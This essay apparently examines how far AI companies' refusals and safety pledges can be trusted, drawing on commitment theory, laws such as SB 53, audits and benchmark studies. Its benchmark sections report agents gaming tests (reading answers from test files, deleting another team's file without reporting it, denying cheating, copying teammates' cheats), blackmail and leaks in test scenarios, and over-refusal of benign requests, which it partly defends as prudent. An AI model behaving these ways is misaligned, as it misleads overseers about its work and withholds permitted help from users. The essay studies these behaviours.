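- After it turns down 250, the chance is 130/150, or 86.7%.

The number of years makes no difference. A company that has turned down 10 every year for a decade is still at 33.3%. So if nobody has ever offered a company good money to break an old refusal, that refusal is weak evidence of what the company will do when somebody does.

### Giving up the freedom to choose

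The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s, when the United States was threatening nuclear war to protect its allies. Carrying out the threat would have been suicidal, so an enemy had little reason to believe it. Schelling's solution was for a state to tie its hands by making it impossible or ruinous to back out. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) quotes his advice to "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Schelling thought the small American force in West Berlin worked this way. It couldn't have stopped a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out.

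An AI company could make it impossible, at least for a while, to do some of the work it has promised to decline, by deleting a model or never collecting the data that a surveillance product needs. Most refusals bind a company much less, since it can remove a sentence from its website in a minute.

The alternative is to make backing out harmful to whoever made the promise. In 1994 James Fearon introduced the term "audience costs" for the political damage leaders suffer when they don't carry out a threat. He argued that democratic leaders suffer more, which makes their threats more believable. A company's most effective audience may be its employees, because they are likely to notice a reversal first and a skilled researcher can leave for a rival.

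Hostages are a much older device. Reiter describes how the Greek city-states exchanged them during the Peloponnesian Wars to support peace agreements. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business, where the hostage is something valuable that one side loses if it breaks the deal. If the company in the example left a deposit of 200 with a third party, breaking its promise would cost 400. The company would then keep its promise in year four but break it in year five, when the market is worth 810. Whoever holds the deposit shouldn't keep it after a breach, since that would give them a reason to declare one.

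The 200 that the company would lose in reputation might be future business worth 20 a year for ten years. If the company expects the race to build the most powerful AI to end in three years, after which its reputation will hardly matter, that reputation is worth only 60. The company then breaks its promise in year three, when the market is worth 90.

### The case for keeping one's hands free

Reiter argues that states seldom tie their hands. Leaders want to stay out of the wrong war, so they leave themselves a way out even when they appear to make a binding commitment. According to Reiter, every alliance since 1945 has had wording flexible enough for a member to justify staying out of an ally's war, and given that wording, no member has clearly violated its treaty. Leaders who want to be believed prefer to sink costs, meaning they spend resources up front, because this adds credibility without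 reducing their freedom.

The finding about treaties is a reason to be wary of judging AI companies by how many promises they break. xAI pledged that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, and nothing it does could break that pledge, so a perfect record on pledges worded this way is no evidence of restraint.

Companies also have respectable reasons for wanting flexibility. A danger threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, or a forbidden use may turn out to save lives. Stopping while a less careful rival carries on may make matters worse. This last worry is the usual argument for an escape clause, which lets a company set its promise aside, for instance if competitors don't match it.

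Reiter's argument is about war, though, where a binding commitment to the wrong decision could kill millions. Reiter expects people to bind themselves more readily when inflexibility does less harm, and for many refusals the harm is a lost contract. A company can also specify its exceptions in advance. It might promise to stay out of face recognition until error rates, as measured by an outside body, fall below a stated figure. The company could then respond to progress, but the people who want the sale wouldn't decide whether the condition had been met.

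Pause pledges are harder to defend in this way, because a company that stops alone may fall behind, and some companies have since loosened their pledges. One remedy is for rivals to stop at the same point. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later training that makes it a useful assistant.

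Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the later training, for example, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. A shared limit is still promising, because a company that holds back loses less if its rivals do too. In the example, that would reduce the 270 instead of raising the 200. But each lab would be making its own commitment, and would still need a reason to keep it.

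### Contracts, boards and auditors

A company can waive a use ban in a customer's contract. To bind itself, it needs a contract with somebody who wants the refusal to last, such as an insurer or an investor. A powerful customer can also press a company to drop a refusal, as the Pentagon did in a dispute with Anthropic that was still in the courts in late 2026.

A company can require its board to approve any reversal. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Arrangements like these make executives argue for a reversal before they carry it out. But the board can still approve the reversal, and outsiders may never hear the arguments.

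The accord that President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed in September 2026 has four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

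*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists dates the companies agreed to in December. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

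None of the four layers requires a company to decline, delay or withdraw anything. An auditor might find that a company had ignored its own danger threshold, but the accord gives the auditor no power to stop the release. The signatories did say it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

What the public learns from an audit also depends on what the auditor may publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made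 redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which Milgrom's sceptical buyer needs to know, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and let them see what its internal risk teams see. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. People with that access could notice if a company quietly stopped keeping a promise, but they would need to be free to say so.

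### California's law on safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, gives a company's own safety framework some legal force. Its main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does to reduce the risks and how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to include a promise to stop.

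The company may also rewrite its framework. After a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. A pause pledge in a framework is therefore enforceable only until the company removes it. In year four of the example, the company could amend the framework, give its reasons and comply with the new version instead of breaking its promise.

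A company that breaches its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is at most 0.2% of the previous year's revenue. If the figures in the example were in millions of dollars, one maximum fine would raise the cost of breaking the promise from 200 to 201.

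The law may do more by exposing breaches. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Contractors lost this protection as the bill went through the legislature. The public may still learn little, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Attorney General will publish only anonymised summaries.

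Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability with three requirements: outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost finds that American regulation of medical devices passes, since the regulator reviews devices before they go on sale and can withdraw its authorisation. SB 53 does reasonably well on the first requirement, but no regulator has to approve the justification a company must write, and the fines are small. In the paper's ratings, which are all one person's judgements, AI labs' voluntary commitments are the weakest of six designs for governing AI, although they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

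SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a system escaping control. Mass surveillance isn't on the list. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It therefore gives little help to a company that refuses military or surveillance work.

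The computing threshold may also leave out important models. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires a framework from any company that has trained even one larger model, but the framework has to cover only the models above the threshold. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

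### Other laws and agreements

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets them decide much of its content. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for makers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine based on turnover grows with the company, which helps when the temptation to break the promise is growing too. On the scale of the example, a company with a turnover of 10,000 could face a fine of 300. If breaking the promise also broke the Act, the total cost would be 500, enough to keep the company to its promise in year four but not in year five.

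The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice also commit to set a maximum acceptable level of risk and not to proceed above it. They can update their frameworks, but they must send the changes to the EU's AI Office. This comes closer to an enforceable pause pledge than anything in California's law, though each company still proposes its own limit.

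American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices. A company that advertised a refusal while secretly making the sale could be liable, and perhaps a company that never meant to keep its word could be too. A company that openly changes its mind is much harder to sue, because its statement was true until then. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, adds little to these protections. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

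### Which refusals the law reaches

| Kind of refusal | What the law adds | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban | SB 53 requires developers to publish general restrictions on use with each new frontier model | Drop or waive the ban, unless the law itself forbids the use |
| Pause pledge | SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and the EU code adds a duty not to exceed the accepted level of risk | Rewrite the pledge and publish the reason |
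| Withheld model | SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally | Release the model once it judges the risks acceptable |
| Staying out of a line of business | Nothing specific | Enter the business, unless a contract prevents it |

The law therefore gives most support to promises about catastrophic accidents and very little to refusals based on values. The EU's AI Act outlaws a few uses, such as social scoring, regardless of company policy, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security. None of the instruments described here would have required Axon even to give a reason for its trial of face recognition in Edmonton.

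## Tests of models: capability scores, refusal rates and published rules

Outsiders can rarely make a company explain why it kept or dropped a refusal, but they can test any model it sells. Researchers have tested whether high capability is a good sign of safe behaviour, and measured how much one can learn from a model's own refusals. If capability were a good sign, customers could judge safety from the benchmark results companies already publish, and refusal lists would add little.

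### How closely safety follows capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

The researchers collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects like mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the order is the same, zero if the rankings are unrelated and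 −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68%.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −28% to −43% |
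| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge that is useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its score on one of those by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of a version of this. The company had reported results on a set of questions about social bias as a safety measure, although the set's creators had included those questions only as a comparison. Scores on those questions had a 77% correlation with capability.

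Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that the difference is between knowledge and behaviour. More capable models knew more about ethics but also flattered users more. A property that correlates highly with capability will probably improve anyway as models get more capable, so it is weak evidence of how much effort a company puts into safety. The property can still be important, since a model that believes fewer falsehoods is safer in some ways.

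The models in that study are now very old, but newer studies have found similar results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary multi-step tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the sample grew to about 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks changed to −0.16, and the one with resisting jailbreaks to +0.34. Knowledge scores therefore predicted usefulness fairly well, but their relationship to safety depended on which models were in the sample. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined models are to act dangerously, likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable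 models in that comparison and among the least safe.

Which company made the model seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rank on the blackmail scenarios and more than half on the jailbreaks. This somewhat supports asking what kind of company built a model, but the study included only a few models from each company and doesn't show what the safer companies did differently.

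Very weak models can also look safe because they are bad at causing harm. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. The scoring counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well even if it tries to carry out the harmful tasks.

### How often agents cheat

The AI testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with several repetitions. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting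 the deletion.

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Capability rank predicts these figures only roughly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newest systems are among the most capable on sale, took the first seven places. Newer models also tended to cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. But a newer model usually has newer safety training as well as more capability, and these results can't separate their effects. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen belong to the same generation, but one cheated more than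 twice as often as the other.

Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the difference between OpenAI's best result and Anthropic's is much less certain than the difference between either result and Grok 4.7's. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

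An average can also hide where a model fails. A model that cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8%, and so would one that cheated 8% of the time in every scenario. A customer could avoid using the first model in the two bad situations, but couldn't avoid the second model's cheating that way. A company that knows which kind of model it has is more competent, in the sense that matters for refusals, than one that knows only the average.

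A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee good results on other safety tests. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on this test, though they did much worse than OpenAI's on cheating.

Other tests have found much more cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited the record of every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's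 own files. Telling the models not to cheat, with explicit warnings about the consequences, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after being told not to.

This weakens the main advantage of capability claims, that a company can prove them by demonstration. A model that finds the answer online has not shown that it can break into anything, so a capability score is good evidence only if somebody has checked how the model got it. Kouremetis found that cheating had inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

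Low rates for agents working alone may also not hold in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In simulated networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so a customer can't assume that a model's solo rate will hold when it works in a team.

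### Why a high refusal rate proves little

A model that screens requests can fail by answering a dangerous one or by refusing a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Youden's J, a common summary of both errors, is the sensitivity minus the share of harmless requests the model refuses. J is 1 for a model that never makes a mistake and 0 for one that can't tell the two kinds of request apart.

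Suppose four models each get 1,000 questions about biology, of which 50 are dangerous:

| Model | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Overall refusal rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses any mention of a virus | 49 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 90.4% | 0.08 |
| Refuses half of all questions at random | 25 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 50% | 0 |
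| Judges each question well | 49 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 6.8% | 0.96 |

Using the overall refusal rate to measure safety would rank the best model last. The crude rule about viruses, which an engineer could write in an afternoon, catches as many dangerous questions as good judgement does.

Some official scoring methods have a similar flaw. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks models to pick out unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

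F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This was better than the scores of five of the 21 real models, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 leading models on the same biology prompts. The test had 47 sets of three prompts, each with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version of a similar research request. A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve either legitimate research or harm. Another 15 prompts were ones that any model should refuse. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

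The live results on the *RefusalBench* website cover 22 models. Nine of them refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. The table shows six of the nine, plus DeepSeek R1, which refused only about 14% of the dangerous prompts.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.97 |
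| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.14 |

A company might reasonably choose to over-refuse, accepting many false refusals to prevent one dangerous answer. A needless refusal loses a biologist some time, whereas one answer to the wrong person could contribute to an epidemic. Over-refusal also annoys paying customers, so a careless company would prefer to avoid it. On this argument, Claude's high rates are evidence that Anthropic takes biological weapons seriously.

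The extra refusals should make the model safer. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every clearly dangerous prompt and every dual-use one, so Opus 4.7 had no room to improve on either, yet it refused more than twice as many benign prompts. There may have been a gain that these prompts couldn't detect, for example against people who disguise their requests. But an outsider who sees only the refusals can't distinguish a deliberate margin of safety from a clumsy filter, and Grok 4.20 refused the dangerous prompts while refusing hardly any benign ones.

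How many dual-use prompts a model should refuse is partly a matter of values. Grok refused 82% of them and Gemini 17%, though both were good at telling benign prompts from clearly dangerous ones. Their makers may just disagree about how much risk to accept for the sake of legitimate research. Counting refusals also misses cases where a model hedges and then helps anyway, which Weidener and Brkić found nine of 18 leading models sometimes did on dual-use prompts.

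### OpenAI's move away from refusals

In 2025, before the *RefusalBench* tests, OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle such requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to refuse makes it judge the user's apparent intent, which the user can disguise. They gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and it refused the blunt version but fully answered the one that read like an engineering specification.

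Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. The model may answer fully, give a general answer without the dangerous details, or decline with an explanation and suggest something safer. During training, one automated grader scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is the product:

reward = h × s

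With made-up scores, a complete answer to a dangerous question might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, earning a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview that points the user to professional standards might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it safely can. Less serious violations lower the reward but don't eliminate it, so the training discourages the worst mistakes most strongly.

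OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and compared the model with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 was more helpful and gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 was better than o3 in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. Safe completion made that model safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found its answers more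 helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own method, but the controlled comparison and the human reviewers make the result fairly convincing.

A company may be able to make its model safer while the model refuses less. A strict count of refusals would record GPT-5's general answer to a dangerous question as a missed refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers still mostly define safety as refusing harmful questions, although recent work has begun to include helpfulness. Until researchers make helpfulness a standard part of the definition, a falling refusal rate could mean either that a company has become careless or that it has found a better method.

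### Do models follow the published rules?

In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models refuse the kinds of request that company policies and government rules warn against. They extracted 314 risk categories from 16 company policies and eight sets of government rules in the European Union, the United States and China. Language models drafted prompts for each category and people revised them, producing 5,694 prompts in total. One prompt gave a bank customer's finances and asked the model to decide whether the customer should get a loan.

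GPT-4o graded the answers of 22 models, and its grades agreed closely with those of human reviewers. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the prompts, while DBRX Instruct, an open model from Databricks, refused 15%. Most models made financial decisions about people without any warning against relying on them, although regulators on three continents had given attention to automated decisions.

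A model could score 100% on this test by refusing everything, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal. Because the test pools rules from different companies, a model can also lose marks for doing something that its own maker allows and another company bans. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a company has failed to enforce its own policy.

Newer work casts doubt on how precisely such tests can measure compliance. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models using five benchmarks that draw on major companies' usage policies, pairing each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scoring method. The scoring method affected the results more than the prompts did. Models in the middle of the ranking changed position substantially depending on the benchmark. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete subjects like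 fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where context matters more in deciding whether an answer breaks the rule.

Refusals on values grounds can be harder to check, because some concern surveillance, and the tests disagree about the closely related area of privacy. An outsider can get a fairly consistent answer about whether a model helps with fraud, but would have more trouble establishing whether it follows a rule about tracking people.

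### Refusals that no policy mentions

Models also refuse things their makers never announced. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for topics a model refuses. They first tried it on Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data is public, and it found more than four-fifths of the 36 topics the data covers. Some of these topics have little to do with danger, such as requests that treat the model as a person.

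They then searched DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Chinese reasoning model, for forbidden topics and found that it refused requests to criticize the Chinese Communist Party. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics did not reveal this. The American company Perplexity had released a version that it said was free of the censorship, and had checked it with a fixed set of questions. That version answered freely at full precision, but many of the political refusals came back when Rager and colleagues ran a compressed copy, which uses less memory.

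A company can therefore test its model, publish an honest statement about what the model will and won't discuss, and still be wrong about the copies that people use. Perplexity made this mistake about censorship, but a company could also make it about a safety rule. The case also suggests a better test of competence than counting refusals, which is to check whether a company's description of its model's behaviour matches what outsiders find when they search for exceptions.

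### From a model's refusals to its maker's

The company has no money at stake in these tests, so they are weak evidence of what its executives will do when a large customer asks for something. A model might refuse to compile a file on someone's movements while its maker negotiates to sell surveillance tools to a government. The company could train a separate version for the government, and outsiders would probably never get to test it.

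The two kinds of refusal sometimes go together, but they can also differ widely. Anthropic had an unusually long list of use bans, and Claude 3 Sonnet refused more than any other model in the test by Zeng and colleagues. xAI, by contrast, made only a vague pause pledge, yet its Grok 4.20 was the best of the 22 models on *RefusalBench* at separating dangerous biology prompts from benign ones. A later xAI model, Grok 4.7, cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Anyone who inferred xAI's general attitude to safety from one of these facts would have wrongly predicted the next.

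Model tests are more useful for checking refusals based on reliability than refusals based on principle. If a company says its system isn't dependable enough to control weapons, testers can measure how often the system makes serious mistakes or exceeds its instructions. If the company accepts a weapons contract two years later, they can run the same tests on the newer system to see whether the stated problem has gone away. Benchmark scores can't establish whether a company that rejected mass surveillance as undemocratic will still reject it next year.

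## Studies that score AI companies' promises against their conduct

Tests of models can't show whether a company keeps its promises. Checking that requires recording what the company promised and looking for evidence of what it did, which two large studies have done for many AI companies. Nearly every company publishes what it forbids, so the studies can't compare these companies with a similar number that don't. Such a comparison would settle a good deal about refusal lists.

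### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, but nobody had the job of checking whether they kept these promises.

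Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. This Wang is not the one who compared models' knowledge scores with their safety, but the team includes Klyman, who counted the use bans. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so many scores were a matter of judgement. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

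| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 50% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

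OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average was 52% according to the abstract, but the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. Palantir, a data analysis company, gets all three points for protecting model weights in the detailed score sheets, on the grounds that it doesn't build frontier models, but none in the summary table. Including those points raises the overall average to 53% and the average for weight security to 23%, and reduces the number of companies with zero on weight security from 11 to 10. The text also describes Anthropic and Microsoft as tied with OpenAI, although their scores in the summary table add up to 80% and 73%. The calculations below use the summary table.

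The high score for labelling is misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks, most of them by default because their main models don't produce sound or images. The low score for weight security is also hard to interpret. A zero means only that the researchers found no suitable document, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Wang and colleagues reply that each of the three points went to at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal. That seems right, but it is a criticism of how little companies disclose, and the 11 that scored zero may still have had good or terrible security.

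The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 39%. Membership may have raised their scores directly, since it earned companies points for sharing information. The members also included the companies with the most advanced models, which the commitments mainly covered.

### Reporting capabilities and reporting forbidden uses

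Four of the seven indicators on public reporting concern how a company describes its main model. A count of the published scores gives these totals:

| What the company publishes | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 16 of 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 |
| The model's limitations | 12 of 16 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 of 16 |

Companies publish forbidden uses almost as readily as they advertise. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces. Legal caution may explain most of the bans, since a company can point to its terms of use when a customer does harm. Whatever the reason, publishing a list of forbidden uses hardly distinguishes one company from another, a situation signalling theory calls pooling.

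Apple is the only one of the 16 companies that didn't get the point for publishing forbidden uses. It scores 14% on the other 29 indicators, while the other companies average 53%. This suggests that companies that publish forbidden uses score better elsewhere, but the comparison group is a single company. Apple also signed about a year after the others and had less than six months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Even if publishing forbidden uses were unrelated to the other indicators, the one company that didn't do it would have a one in 16 chance of scoring lowest on them.

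The standard for this point was also low, as neither Scale AI nor Palantir had to show that it had ever turned a customer away. Scale AI, which prepares training data and builds AI tools for the military, earned the point with a 2022 acceptable use policy that predated the White House commitments. Palantir earned it with its ordinary terms and conditions.

A statement of limitations should be better evidence of competence, because to write one a company has to know where its model fails. Apple, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI did not earn the point for this indicator. They average 44% on the other 29 indicators, compared with 54% for the 12 companies that earned it. Apple accounts for the whole difference. The other three also average 54%, because OpenAI's very high score offsets two low ones.

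OpenAI's score of zero for limitations looks harsh. Its published system card for the o1 model described a number of safety problems, but the researchers wanted a comprehensive description of the model's limits. Cohere, a Canadian developer, got the point for listing the languages its model supports. Someone judging whether a company understands its model's failures would surely learn more from OpenAI's document.

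The other three indicators on public reporting cover whether companies report safety evaluations, the results of adversarial tests, and the model's effects on problems like bias. The companies earned 17 of the 48 points available for these assessments (35%), compared with 55 of the 64 points available for describing their models (86%).

Publishing such assessments predicts the rest of a company's score better than publishing forbidden uses does. The nine companies that earned at least one of the 17 points average 66% on the other 27 indicators, while the seven that earned none average 39%. However, this grouping was chosen after the scores were seen, and the nine include all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Outside the forum, the three companies with points average 48%, compared with 39% for the seven without, a gap that could easily be chance.

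### What 16 companies can show

A sample of 16 companies can reveal only large differences. When 12 publish their limitations and four don't, the two groups' average scores would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The study could therefore miss a moderate but real connection between admitting limitations and keeping promises.

The study covers all 16 companies that signed and has no comparison group of companies that didn't, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Scale AI's old use policy is a clear case where they didn't. Wang and colleagues recommend that, after six months, future signatories publish a report on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell new actions from ones the company would have taken anyway.

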